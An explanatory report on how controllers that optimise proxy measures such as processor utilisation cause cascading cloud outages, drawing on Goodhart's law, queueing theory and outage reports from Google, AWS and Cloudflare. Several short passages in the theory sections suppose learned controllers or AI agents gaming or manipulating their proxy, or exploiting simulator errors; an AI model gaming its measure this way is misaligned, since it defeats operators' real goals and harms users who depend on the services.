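# How automated optimisation of a proxy measure can cause cascading service outages

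## What automated controllers optimise, and what counts as a proxy failure

Cloud services such as video sites, online banking and web hosting run on thousands of computers in data centres, and software does most of the minute-by-minute work of managing them. It adds machines when traffic rises, steers traffic away from machines that look faulty, and adjusts the fans and water that cool the building. Such a program is a controller, which repeatedly measures a system and changes it to bring the measurement closer to a target. Operators want users to get correct answers quickly, but the controller usually acts on a stand-in for that goal, or proxy, such as how busy the processors are. Bringing the proxy closer to its target usually helps the service too, but it can sometimes harm it. Because services rely on one another, the failure of one part can then make the failure of others more likely,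 which engineers call a cascading failure.

### Servers, requests and dependencies

Here, a server is a computer (or a guaranteed share of one) running a copy of some program, and a request is a single message asking that program for something, such as a web page or an account balance. Each server can answer only so many requests per second. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, describes a hypothetical data centre with 100 copies of a program that can each handle 500 requests per second, so the site can handle 50,000. If 40,000 are arriving per second, the site can lose up to 20 servers and still cope. The capacity that operators keep unused is called headroom. Processor utilisation is the share of available computing time that a server is using.

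Latency is the time a service takes to respond to a request. Operators usually write down their target as a service-level objective (SLO). Google's *Service Level Objectives*, from the same handbook, gives the example that 99 percent of calls should finish in under 100 milliseconds. According to the chapter, "sometimes only a proxy is available". For example, users experience latency on their own screens, but engineers tend to measure it at the server, which an article in ACM Queue describes as relatively easy to instrument. Server measurements don't include delays caused by a slow script in the user's browser.

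A dependency is a service or resource that another service needs to work. One click can set off a long chain of requests between services, so dozens of programs may depend on the same database without their owners knowing one another. Two automatic mechanisms deal with faults along the chain. A health check is a test whose result decides whether a server keeps receiving traffic, and failover moves traffic from a component judged faulty to another one. The moved traffic uses up spare capacity on the component that receives it.

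### Three controllers and their proxies

Google's chapter on objectives describes a control loop with four steps: measure, compare the result with the objective, work out what action would bring the result back to the objective, and take that action. An automated controller runs the same loop but uses a formula for the two middle steps, then waits for the action to take effect before measuring again.

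An autoscaler adds or removes servers according to measured load. Its operators want enough servers to answer everyone on time and no more, since idle machines cost money. The usual proxy is average processor utilisation. AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025), documentation from Amazon's cloud business, compares the arrangement to a thermostat: with a target of 50 percent, the autoscaler adds servers above that figure and removes them below it. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, which documents the autoscaler in a popular open-source system for running software across many machines, gives the arithmetic:

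desired servers = current servers × (current measurement ÷ target), rounded up

With a target of 60 percent, the controller therefore increases four servers running at 90 percent to six. By default it repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the measurement is within 10 percent of the target. Before removing servers, it uses the highest server count it calculated in the past five minutes, so a brief drop in load does not reduce capacity.

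Users notice latency rather than utilisation, but AWS lists latency among the metrics that do not work for this purpose. The formula needs a metric that changes in proportion to the number of servers, and latency does not reliably do that. Utilisation roughly does, but its readings arrive late, since Amazon's standard monitoring reports every five minutes unless the customer switches on one-minute monitoring. A new server also needs time to warm up before it is useful. AWS advises setting the target as high as possible with "a reasonable buffer" for surges, so the whole service's headroom depends on someone's estimate of what is reasonable.

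A load balancer chooses which server receives each request. The goal is a fast and correct answer, but nobody can measure that before the server has answered. Google's *Load Balancing in the Datacenter* describes several substitutes that the company has used. One policy counts the unanswered requests a sender has given each server, and picks among the servers with the fewest. The count is available immediately, but it is crude because the most demanding requests at Google can take a thousand times as much processor time as the least demanding, and each sender counts only its own requests. Another policy weights servers by the successful requests they handle and the utilisation this requires. Utilisation means little at a single instant, so engineers average it over a window, and the average is out of date by the time the balancer uses it.

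The operators of a cooling system want to prevent any server from overheating at the lowest cost in electricity and water. According to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025), most data centres still give each air-conditioning unit its own proportional-integral-derivative controller, which sets the output using the current gap between reading and target, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. Staff tune it by hand and run it conservatively. The reading is typically air temperature at a limited number of points, used as a proxy for the temperature of thousands of chips, and it lags behind the computing work that produces the heat. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, who study data-centre cooling, point out that heat couples the servers to the cooling plant but operators run the two separately, so the cooling controller may receive no information about upcoming computing work.

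### The test for a proxy failure

An outage involves a proxy failure only if the controller responded to its measurement as designed and that response harmed the goal. If an autoscaler adds servers during a surge, but too slowly to save the service, the outage does not meet the second condition, because adding servers helped.

Google's load-balancing chapter describes a case that meets both. A broken server can often return an error much faster than a healthy one can process a request. Its count of unanswered requests therefore stays low, so the balancer sends it more traffic and more users get errors. Google's engineers, who say they learned about this problem from experience, call it sinkholing. The hand-written rule worked as designed. The engineers fixed the problem by changing the measure to count recent errors as if they were unanswered requests.

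Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 was a different kind of failure, though superficially similar. Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies, and some of them bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. If it withdraws the announcement, nobody can reach those addresses. In the company's own report, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain that staff had been removing prefixes by hand at customers' request, and that engineers wrote a recurring clean-up job to replace this risky manual step. The job was meant to fetch the prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them, but its request included the parameter "pending_delete" with no value. Because the value was empty, the server skipped the code that returns the deletion list and returned every prefix instead. The job treated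 them all as awaiting deletion and started deleting them.

It ran from 17:56 UTC until an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then, about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought to Cloudflare had been withdrawn, or about a quarter. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline, from the first withdrawals to the last repair at 23:03, is an hour shorter. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service depended on Cloudflare, reported about three and a quarter hours of impact. Its staff tried to re-announce their addresses through Cloudflare's dashboard, but the option was unavailable.

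In a shortened trade press account, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) wrote that the job misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. According to Cloudflare, the server misread the value and the job acted on the result. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, an engineer's commentary, Hochstein (2026) attributes the fault to a mismatch between the two programs in how the flag should be passed, as the server was designed to receive something like "pending_delete=true".

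The job deleted exactly what was on its list, but the list was wrong because of a mistake in the job's own query. With that query written correctly, the same job would serve the same purpose without doing harm. Google's load balancer code was already correct, so correct coding would not have prevented that failure. A practical way to apply the test is to check whether the repair makes the code match the design or changes what the design measures. The distinction matters less for limiting the damage. Cloudflare now plans a brake that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly, which would work on either kind of failure.

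### Three ways to optimise one variable badly

The simplest problem is a wrong or missing measurement. A server that has just started may show high processor use because it is still loading its own software, and a server in trouble may send no reading at all. Kubernetes ignores processor readings from servers that are still starting. Where a reading is missing, Kubernetes assumes the server's use is on target when removing servers and zero when adding them, which makes either change smaller. AWS's autoscaler stops scaling until data return. These defaults are sensible guesses, but during a real surge the assumption of zero slows the growth that the service needs. A case meets the test for a proxy failure if the controller correctly handles a false reading from elsewhere, but not if the mistake is in the controller's own code. The two can be hard to tell apart, as the Cloudflare case shows.

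An accurate measurement that no longer tracks the goal is harder to spot. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people make it a target, describes much of this problem. *Load is not what you should balance* (Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Google. A program runs on 100 identical machines and is guaranteed 40 percent of each machine's processor. On two of the machines, other programs are using the entire remaining 60 percent; the other 98 have spare capacity. Demand then rises to 110 percent of the guarantee, or 44 percent of each machine. A balancer that equalises utilisation perfectly gives every machine that same load. On 98 machines, the program borrows idle capacity and carries on. On the other two, there is no capacity to borrow, so the machine throttles the program and 2 percent of all requests may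 suffer, although only about 0.18 percent of the total load did not fit.

Averaging utilisation hides short overloads. In Google's data for the YouTube homepage, one-minute averages showed every server within its limit, while one-second samples showed bursts to nearly twice the limit. Google replaced the utilisation-based balancer with one that chooses servers by estimated latency and by the number of requests each has in progress. The slowest responses became 40 to 50 percent faster, and errors from imbalance almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the old balancer was making the service worse for users, though Google was reporting on its own system. The new balancer also samples servers differently, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the better proxy. There is also some reason to doubt that any proxy will prove permanently right, because the new balancer uses a version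 of one that the earlier Google chapter had criticised, the count of unanswered requests, now counted at the server and combined with latency.

Whether a measurement tracks the goal can depend on what the controller does with it. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, an AWS guide by Haken, separates shallow health checks, which test only the server itself, from deep ones, which also test whether it can reach dependencies such as a database. If the database has a brief fault, every server fails its deep check, and the result is accurate because none of them can do its job. The load balancer then "fails open", meaning that it sends traffic to all the servers because none is passing. An autoscaler acting on the same result replaces every server, although the servers are sound, and users wait for the replacements to start, possibly for much longer than the fault would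 have lasted. Haken advises never connecting deep checks to the autoscaler.

Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer*, a consultancy's account of a small real case, describes the same pattern. Heavy load slowed a database, the health checks timed out, and the balancer dropped the application servers while the autoscaler replaced them. With no servers querying it, the database recovered, the checks passed, traffic returned and the cycle began again. The alarm was set to page staff after 15 minutes of downtime, but each cycle was shorter than that, so it never paged anyone.

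In the third kind of case, the controller's goal leaves out harm to another service. An autoscaler that holds its own servers at 50 percent does not measure the shared database those servers query. Adding ten servers may bring its reading back to target but push the database over its limit. A milder form of this happens constantly on shared machines. Google has seen programs from unrelated teams change one another's performance by up to 20 percent as they compete for memory caches and network bandwidth. In such cases the controller may fully meet its owners' goal, so "the goal" in the test has to mean the goal of whoever is responsible for the whole system. Otherwise, no case of this kind would count as a proxy failure. This kind may be the most important of the three for cascades, because the harm begins in a dependency that other services share.

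### Rules, learned controllers and AI agents

Engineers wrote nearly all the rules described so far by hand. A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one that sets the airflow into data centres. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts. Meta did this in a simulator and reports average savings of 20 percent in fan energy and 4 percent in water at a pilot region. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* calls simulator-trained controllers hardly deployable in real data centres and favours learning from past operating records. AI agents are a separate category. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to real systems through tools.

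Labels are a poor guide to the kind of controller in use. AWS advertises its target-tracking policies as able to "learn your actual load patterns", while its technical documentation describes a target, a measurement and an alarm. "AI" in the broad sense can cover all of this, so it helps to identify what chose the action in each outage.

Outages caused by hand-written rules are relevant to the other two kinds because a real proxy failure comes from the relation between the measure and the goal. If Google's sinkholing rule were replaced with a neural network trained to send requests wherever the fewest are waiting, the broken server would still attract the traffic. Speed, authority over many machines and shared dependencies would also stay the same.

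The inference is weaker about how often such failures happen and what form they take. A learned controller can draw on many signals and might detect that the fast server is returning only errors. It might equally improve its score in a way no engineer would have written down, or behave oddly in conditions missing from its training data, which are likely to include a major outage. Failure rates for rule-based controllers therefore do not carry over to learned ones.

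The test is also harder to apply to learned controllers and AI agents than to hand-written rules. Investigators can read a hand-written rule and check whether the controller followed it. With a learned controller, they have to compare the action with its training objective, which companies may not publish. An AI agent can choose which measurements to look at and which commands to run, so investigators have to establish what its proxy was before they can ask whether it pursued that proxy correctly.

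## Theory: when improving a measure harms the goal

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rephrasing that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's wording suits data centres because the purpose of an autoscaler is control. But an operator can't work out from either wording when the regularity will collapse or how much harm will follow. Since 2018, several researchers have tried to make this precise using definitions, theorems and small simulations. These methods can show how a proxy failure is possible, but not how often real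 controllers cause one.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a hypothetical regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and who keeps only the states of the world where the metric is above some threshold. The paper distinguishes four ways the metric can fail. None of its examples concerns data centres, but each kind of failure has a counterpart there.

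In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus random noise. An engineer who load-tests 50 configurations and picks the fastest will get one that is probably good and probably also lucky, so it will tend to run slower in production than it did in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the luck. Both views can hold because the engineer can predict the average slowdown without knowing which configurations were lucky. The fastest configuration in the test is also still likely to be faster in production than one chosen at random.

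Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Operators who have only run their servers at 30 to 60 percent utilisation may see latency rise gently and draw a straight line through the data. At 95 percent, long queues form and latency is far higher than the line predicts. Sometimes the reading has a different cause. Low utilisation usually means that few requests are arriving, but it can also mean that requests are stuck. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

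Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but many windmills in one place slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If long answers tend to be better only because informative answers are long, rewarding length produces longer answers of the same quality. In a service, low utilisation tends to accompany fast responses because light demand causes both. If every request is waiting for the same slow database, adding application servers will lower average utilisation without speeding up responses.

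In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own goals exploits the metric. Suppose an overloaded service drops requests marked "unimportant" first. Teams that notice this will mark all their requests as important, and the label will soon carry no information. According to the 2022 paper, the models it tested were too weak for this variant to be expected, but more capable systems might one day manipulate their proxies. With hand-written controllers, the other party is usually a person or another team, but an AI agent could itself exploit the metric.

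### How strong selection becomes useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from a simple equation:

measure = goal + discrepancy

They then keep only the options with the highest measure and ask how the goal changes as the selection gets stricter. Stricter selection eventually stops helping under what they call the weak version of Goodhart's law, and starts to do harm under the strong version. Which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become less likely.

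To see why, suppose that the goal always lies between 0 and 1 and that the threshold is 10. An option with a goal value of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9 to reach the threshold, and an option with a goal value of 0 needs at least 10. The argument then depends on how far each option exceeds the threshold once it has reached it.

When the discrepancy between measure and goal has an exponential tail, each extra unit of discrepancy cuts the probability by the same factor. The expected overshoot above the threshold is then the same however much discrepancy an option needed to reach it, so good and bad options that clear the threshold have the same average score on the measure. Under this result, called the weak law, measure and goal are uncorrelated among those options, and the average goal value levels off as the threshold rises.

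With a power-law tail, very large discrepancies stay fairly likely, and the expected overshoot grows with the discrepancy required to pass. If the probability density falls as the discrepancy to the power of −3.5, the expected overshoot is two-thirds of the discrepancy required. The option with a goal of 1 overshoots by 6 on average and ends at 16, while the option with a goal of 0 overshoots by about 6.7 and ends at 16.7. Among the options that pass, the worse ones now have the higher measure, so a stricter threshold favours them, which is the strong law. In the case El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the average goal first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to where it would have been with no selection.

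Discrepancies between measure and goal are much less of a problem when they are normally distributed, because the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. For heavier tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for the strictest selection that is still safe. Even at a correlation of 0.99, which few operators would think to question, choosing less than about the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

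These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which limits the damage. A better option is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so on average selection can't do worse than choosing at random. It can only lose the improvement that milder selection would have brought. An outage is worse, because the service would have been better off if the controller had done nothing. For this to happen, the discrepancy has to be large particularly when the goal is going badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can then grow without limit, even if the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal.

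A made-up example shows how little it takes. Suppose operators record utilisation at 1,000 moments. In 990 of them it reflects demand, so a low reading means that there are servers to spare. In the other 10, requests are blocked waiting for something else, the processors sit idle and users get no answers. Suppose also that the blocked moments are all among the 20 with the lowest utilisation. A controller that removes servers when utilisation is low is in effect choosing from the bottom of this list:

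| Moments chosen, lowest utilisation first | Blocked moments among them | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |

How often the proxy is wrong matters less than where on its scale the errors occur. The proxy is right 99 percent of the time, but it is wrong half the time when the strictest controller acts on it. Slack's autoscaler removed servers after such a misleading reading during an outage in January 2021. If blocked requests kept the processors busy instead, the moments when requests were blocked would not be among the lowest 20, and the same rule would be safe from this error.

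In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine two cases in which goal and discrepancy depend on each other. In the first, both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The correlation fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, so a fading correlation does not prove harm. They call this case benign. In the second, large discrepancies tend to come with low values of the goal, as in the example of the blocked requests, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum.

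A thinner tail makes this decline faster. If the threshold is ten times the smallest possible discrepancy and the goal averages 1 before selection, the approximation gives an average after selection of about 1/100 for a tail with shape parameter 3, and about 1/1,000 for a thinner tail with shape parameter 4. Although this is a single constructed example, it shows that checking for heavy tails is not a reliable safeguard when errors and outcomes are linked.

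*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't write down everything they want, so they can't know the tail of the discrepancy or locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. The paper therefore calls for a limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. It also treats the strong law as the plausible default, but this is a judgement, since the theorems cover only particular distributions. Service operators are better placed because they can count the errors that reached users. However, they seldom have much data from the rare conditions where the breaking point lies, so the case for a margin seems sound for them too. For an autoscaler, the margin might be a minimum number of servers or a cap on how many it may remove at once. The theory gives no guidance on how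 large the margin should be.

### What the measure leaves out

The measure discussed so far captures the whole goal, but inaccurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) covers the case of a measure that captures some parts of the goal perfectly and omits the rest. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a shared constraint prevents all of them from rising together. A machine receives a measure based on only some of the attributes and keeps improving its score.

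If the machine reaches a stable state, every attribute omitted from the measure will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could still trade a little of that attribute for more of something in the measure. The paper illustrates this with a content recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimising a measure that contains any two of these raises the total value at first but later pushes it below where it started.

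Driving an attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee an arbitrarily large loss only under further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. The machine must also keep optimising the same measure to the end. The result then holds for any method of optimisation, so a hand-written rule is no safer than a learned one.

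Headroom is an obvious example of an attribute that a measure might omit. Google's hypothetical data centre from the previous section has 100 servers, 20 more than it needs for the 40,000 requests arriving per second. Suppose a controller's measure includes only the requests answered now and the cost of the machines. The controller can improve the measure by removing 20 servers, and every user will still get an answer. But the remaining 80 have no headroom, so if one fails, the site can handle only 39,500 requests per second. The measure doesn't reflect the lost headroom until a server fails.

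The theorem only partly applies here. Headroom can't fall below zero, so the harm has a limit, although an outage at a bank may still be serious. More importantly, an ordinary autoscaler stops at a target instead of maximising a measure, and a target of 60 percent keeps some headroom by design. Sustained pressure to reduce headroom is more likely to come from people. If managers raise the target at every cost review because nothing went wrong the previous year, the company as a whole behaves much like the machine in the model. The target also protects headroom only on the autoscaler's own servers, not on a shared database.

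Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to prevent the machine from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the measure is a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The second is to keep revising the measure to include whatever currently matters most. This would suit a service where headroom matters much more during a surge than on a quiet night. The guarantee for the second remedy applies when the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Kubernetes' autoscaler recalculates much faster than engineers can revise a target. Its five-minute wait before removing servers gives them a little time, but probably not enough to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

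### Proxy failure as a general phenomenon

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that economics, neuroscience, ecology and AI share a mechanism in which a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon saw tailless rats around the city, and some residents had started breeding rats. The paper argues that regulators use proxies anyway because they can't observe most goals directly, can't foresee every consequence, and need a single scale for ranking their options.

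According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that they can raise the proxy without serving the goal. The agents need more than one way of producing the proxy, but they don't need intentions.

The sinkholing problem at Google fits this closely. The load balancer is the regulator, the servers are the agents, and the count of unanswered requests is the proxy. A server can keep its count low by answering quickly or by failing quickly. An autoscaler fits less well, because its servers don't compete for anything and it only changes the size of the pool.

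John and colleagues also use "proxy failure" too broadly for classifying outages, since they count any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one. They stress that pressure does not guarantee failure, and that outside pressure on the regulator tends to limit the divergence. A cloud company that loses customers after each outage is under this kind of pressure. If outages are rare, however, it could rely on a bad proxy for years before anything forces a change.

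The journal printed commentaries with the article, and some dispute how widely its account applies. One objection is that rules of thumb also rely on proxies, but feedback does not make them fail, perhaps because the regulator and agents want the same thing when such rules succeed. That may well be true of people, but a shared goal can't be the whole explanation for machines. Google owned both the load balancer and the servers, and nobody stood to gain from misleading the balancer, but the proxy still failed.

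Another objection is that two of the biological examples, runaway sexual selection and the competition among newborn marsupials, are not failures, and that how hard a signal is to produce deserves more attention. The second point applies well to services, because sinkholing depends on errors taking little work to produce. A proxy that a server could satisfy only by doing the real work would be less likely to mislead.

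*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024) argues that a varied and changing pool of agents makes proxy failure milder. Operators, however, usually run many identical copies of a program, which are likely to respond to the same fault in the same way. A drawback of variety is that engineers would have more versions to test and repair.

### When the controller changes its next measurement

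Most of the mathematics above describes selection, in which someone picks the options that score best on the measure from a fixed set. A controller also changes the system that produces its next reading. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, while causal Goodhart needs an intervention.

Repeated readings can help operators by letting the controller correct its own errors. If 20 servers are running at 30 percent utilisation and the target is 60 percent, the Kubernetes formula from the previous section cuts them to 10. If demand really is low, the same work now falls on half as many servers, the next reading is about 60 percent and the controller stops. If noise in the reading led it to remove one server too many, the next reading will be too high and the controller will add the server back. Models of one-off selection miss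 this correction, so they probably overstate the harm from small random errors.

It can also make a single mistake much worse. Suppose each server can work on a fixed number of requests at once, and all those requests are waiting on a slow network. Removing servers then leaves the others just as idle. The next reading is still 30 percent, so the controller keeps halving the pool, from 20 servers to 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. With the five-minute wait before each removal, this takes about 25 minutes unless the operators have set a minimum. If the bottleneck is instead a database that completes a fixed number of requests per second, the total work stays the same, so halving the pool doubles its utilisation and the controller stops at 10. This is still an error, since 10 servers may be too few once the database recovers, but the error does not grow.

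The reading and the rule are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on how the system responds to the removal. Past readings do not contain information about that response if the controller has never acted in those conditions.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an algorithm can change its environment, and so the data it later receives, without learning anything. Such feedback can therefore arise with hand-written controllers. They also simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shift a user's tastes, and drew 100,000 settings for it at random. The measure they used to choose among the settings underestimated this shift. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, when another setting would have scored 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about practice, and they say that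 their theorems do not cover such feedback. Maier and colleagues also leave it out of their argument, because they consider research on it too preliminary.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models a sequence of actions. An agent can stay in a state that is only a means to its goal, or move on to the goal, which brings a large reward followed by a very long wait in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the means a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the best policy by that proxy is to stay at the means forever. Similarly, a learned controller that receives a small reward for keeping backup servers ready might never send them traffic. The paper's example depends on its particular numbers, but it suggests that a slight flaw in a proxy can matter more when actions have lasting consequences.

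Three of the theoretical results seem safe to apply to real controllers. A high average correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe, because a controller may act mainly at the extremes. Errors in the proxy that coincide with trouble are far more dangerous than random errors. A resource missing from the measure is at risk whenever the controller can improve the measure by using it up.

The models' exact thresholds don't apply to real autoscalers. Utilisation can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so theorems about ever larger values of the measure don't literally describe it. The models also leave out the delays in a real autoscaler's readings and actions.

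The selection models probably fit learned controllers best, at least during training. Engineers who train a cooling controller in a simulator search a large set of policies for one that gets a high simulated score, which serves as the proxy measure. This is close to what the theorems assume, and a stronger search has more opportunity to find policies that exploit the simulator's errors. Once the controller is running, its actions affect its own readings, just as a hand-written controller's do. The selection models fit worst for an AI agent that chooses what to measure, because it has no fixed proxy to put into the equation.

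## Theory: how a local error spreads through dependencies

A controller can make an error in managing its own service without harming others. Whether the harm spreads depends mainly on how much spare capacity the neighbouring services have and how other software reacts when requests start to fail. Engineers have studied both factors with queueing theory, simulations and worked examples. The controllers in this work almost always follow hand-written rules.

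### Why high utilisation is fragile

The simplest model of a busy server is the M/M/1 queue. Requests arrive at random and wait in a single line for one server, which takes a random amount of time to handle each one. The two Ms stand for "memoryless", which means that the time a request has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it needs.

A new request has to wait for the requests ahead of it and then needs its own service time. If there are L requests ahead of it on average, then:

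response time = service time + L × service time

By a result called Little's law, L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean response time. The arrival rate multiplied by the service time is simply the utilisation, so the last term above equals utilisation × response time. Rearranging gives:

mean response time = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The average request takes twice its service time at 50 percent utilisation, 10 times its service time at 90 percent, and 20 times at 95 percent. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds only about a tenth to the response time, but going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it.

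Suppose a service has enough work to keep 45 servers fully busy and spreads it at random over 90. Each request needs 10 milliseconds of service, so at 50 percent utilisation the mean response time is 20 milliseconds. A controller rewarded for high utilisation can remove 40 of the servers, which raises utilisation to 90 percent and the mean response time to 100 milliseconds. Many users won't notice the delay. If demand then grows by 10 percent, utilisation reaches 99 percent and the mean response time rises towards one second. With the original 90 servers, it would have been 22 milliseconds.

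The formula gives a long-run average and assumes that the queue can grow without limit. Servers that share one queue respond faster than it predicts, because a request can go to whichever server is free, but their response times also climb steeply as utilisation nears 100 percent.

Headroom also determines how quickly a backlog clears. A server that can handle 10 requests per second and receives 9.5 has 0.5 per second to spare, so a backlog of 100 takes about 200 seconds to clear. If it receives 5 per second, the backlog takes about 20 seconds. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out that a plain M/M/1 queue never gets stuck as long as requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them. High utilisation therefore slows recovery, but a lasting outage requires another mechanism.

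### How failed servers pass on their load

When a server fails, the load balancer sends its share of the traffic to the others. Suppose 100 identical servers run at 70 percent utilisation, and each fails above 90 percent. Together they carry as much work as 70 fully busy servers. If 14 fail, the remaining 86 run at 81 percent, which they can sustain. If 23 fail, the remaining 77 run at 91 percent, so they fail too and the whole service goes down.

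Now suppose that a defect in a new software version makes each server fail above 80 percent utilisation. Losing 14 servers is then enough to bring down all 100. The defect doesn't show in the utilisation figures, because the servers still run at 70 percent until the first ones fail. A higher utilisation target is also dangerous. If the limit is the original 90 percent but the servers start at 85 percent, losing six is enough to bring down the service.

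Real servers differ from one another, so they tend to fail in succession. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a group of servers that is handling 1,000 requests per second when another group fails, raising the first group's load to 1,200. Its servers run out of memory or processor time and some crash, so the group answers far fewer than 1,000 requests per second. The load balancer then moves traffic to other groups and overloads them too. This may take only a couple of minutes because the controllers act quickly.

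This can be a proxy failure, because a health check measures whether a server is working now, not whether it could take on more traffic. Google's fix for sinkholing, steering traffic away from servers that return errors, has a similar weakness. Google warns that this can make a cascade worse, because when an overloaded server returns a few errors, the other servers have to absorb its traffic.

Once most of a service's servers are crashing, load has to fall well below its normal level before the service can recover. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests per second and starts to collapse at 11,000. If only 10 percent of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000. Otherwise, each server that restarts receives more requests than it can handle and crashes again.

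Overload can also change form as it reaches a dependency. In another of Google's examples, a program has bad settings for garbage collection, which frees memory the program no longer needs. Garbage collection takes up processor time, so requests take longer and more of them are in memory at once. This leaves less room for the program's cache, where it keeps data it may need again. With less data cached, the program sends more requests to the service behind it, which becomes overloaded and fails its health checks. If another team owns that service, its engineers may struggle to trace the outage to a memory setting in the first program.

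### How retries multiply

Programs usually respond to a failed request by sending it again. A retry often works when the fault is brief, such as a network glitch, but it adds load when the service is already overloaded. Retries also multiply when several layers of a service each retry.

Suppose a web page calls an account service, the account service calls a permissions service, and the permissions service calls a database. Each caller makes up to three attempts, which is the default in AWS's software library for the Kotlin programming language. If the database never responds, the permissions service tries it three times before reporting a failure. The account service then calls the permissions service again, up to three times in all, and the page does the same with the account service. One page view can therefore cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database requests.

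Retries multiply the load much less when only some attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of database requests per page view is (1 − p²⁷) ÷ (1 − p). This gives 2 when half the attempts fail, about 9 when 90 percent fail, and 27 when they all fail. Retries therefore add the most load when the database is least able to handle it. In an overload, the failures aren't independent, because each retry makes the next failure more likely.

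Google's chapter shows how retries can make a small overload grow. A server that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. A second later, clients retry those 100 as another 10,100 new requests arrive, so the server rejects 200, then 300 the second after that. If rejecting a request takes much work, the overload may continue even after users' demand falls to 9,000 requests per second.

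According to *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026), advice on retries usually covers a single program calling another, and is sound for that case. The paper also reports simulations of whole services, with 100 trials per configuration. When many failures happened together, standard retry policies reduced the share of successful requests by a quarter, while policies that adapted to conditions caused no such loss. The paper proposed one of the adaptive policies itself, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

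An autoscaler may also count retries as new demand. *RetryGuard* (2025) compared its retry controller with the default settings of Istio, a program that manages traffic between services, at 150 to 200 percent load. The service peaked at 616 copies and rejected 5 percent of requests with Istio's defaults, compared with 209 copies and 4 percent with RetryGuard. The additional copies were expensive, brought users no visible benefit and could have overloaded a shared database.

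### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common framework for these self-sustaining overloads, with three states. In the stable state, a service recovers from a surge by itself. In the vulnerable state, it normally works just as well, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable failure state, where a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

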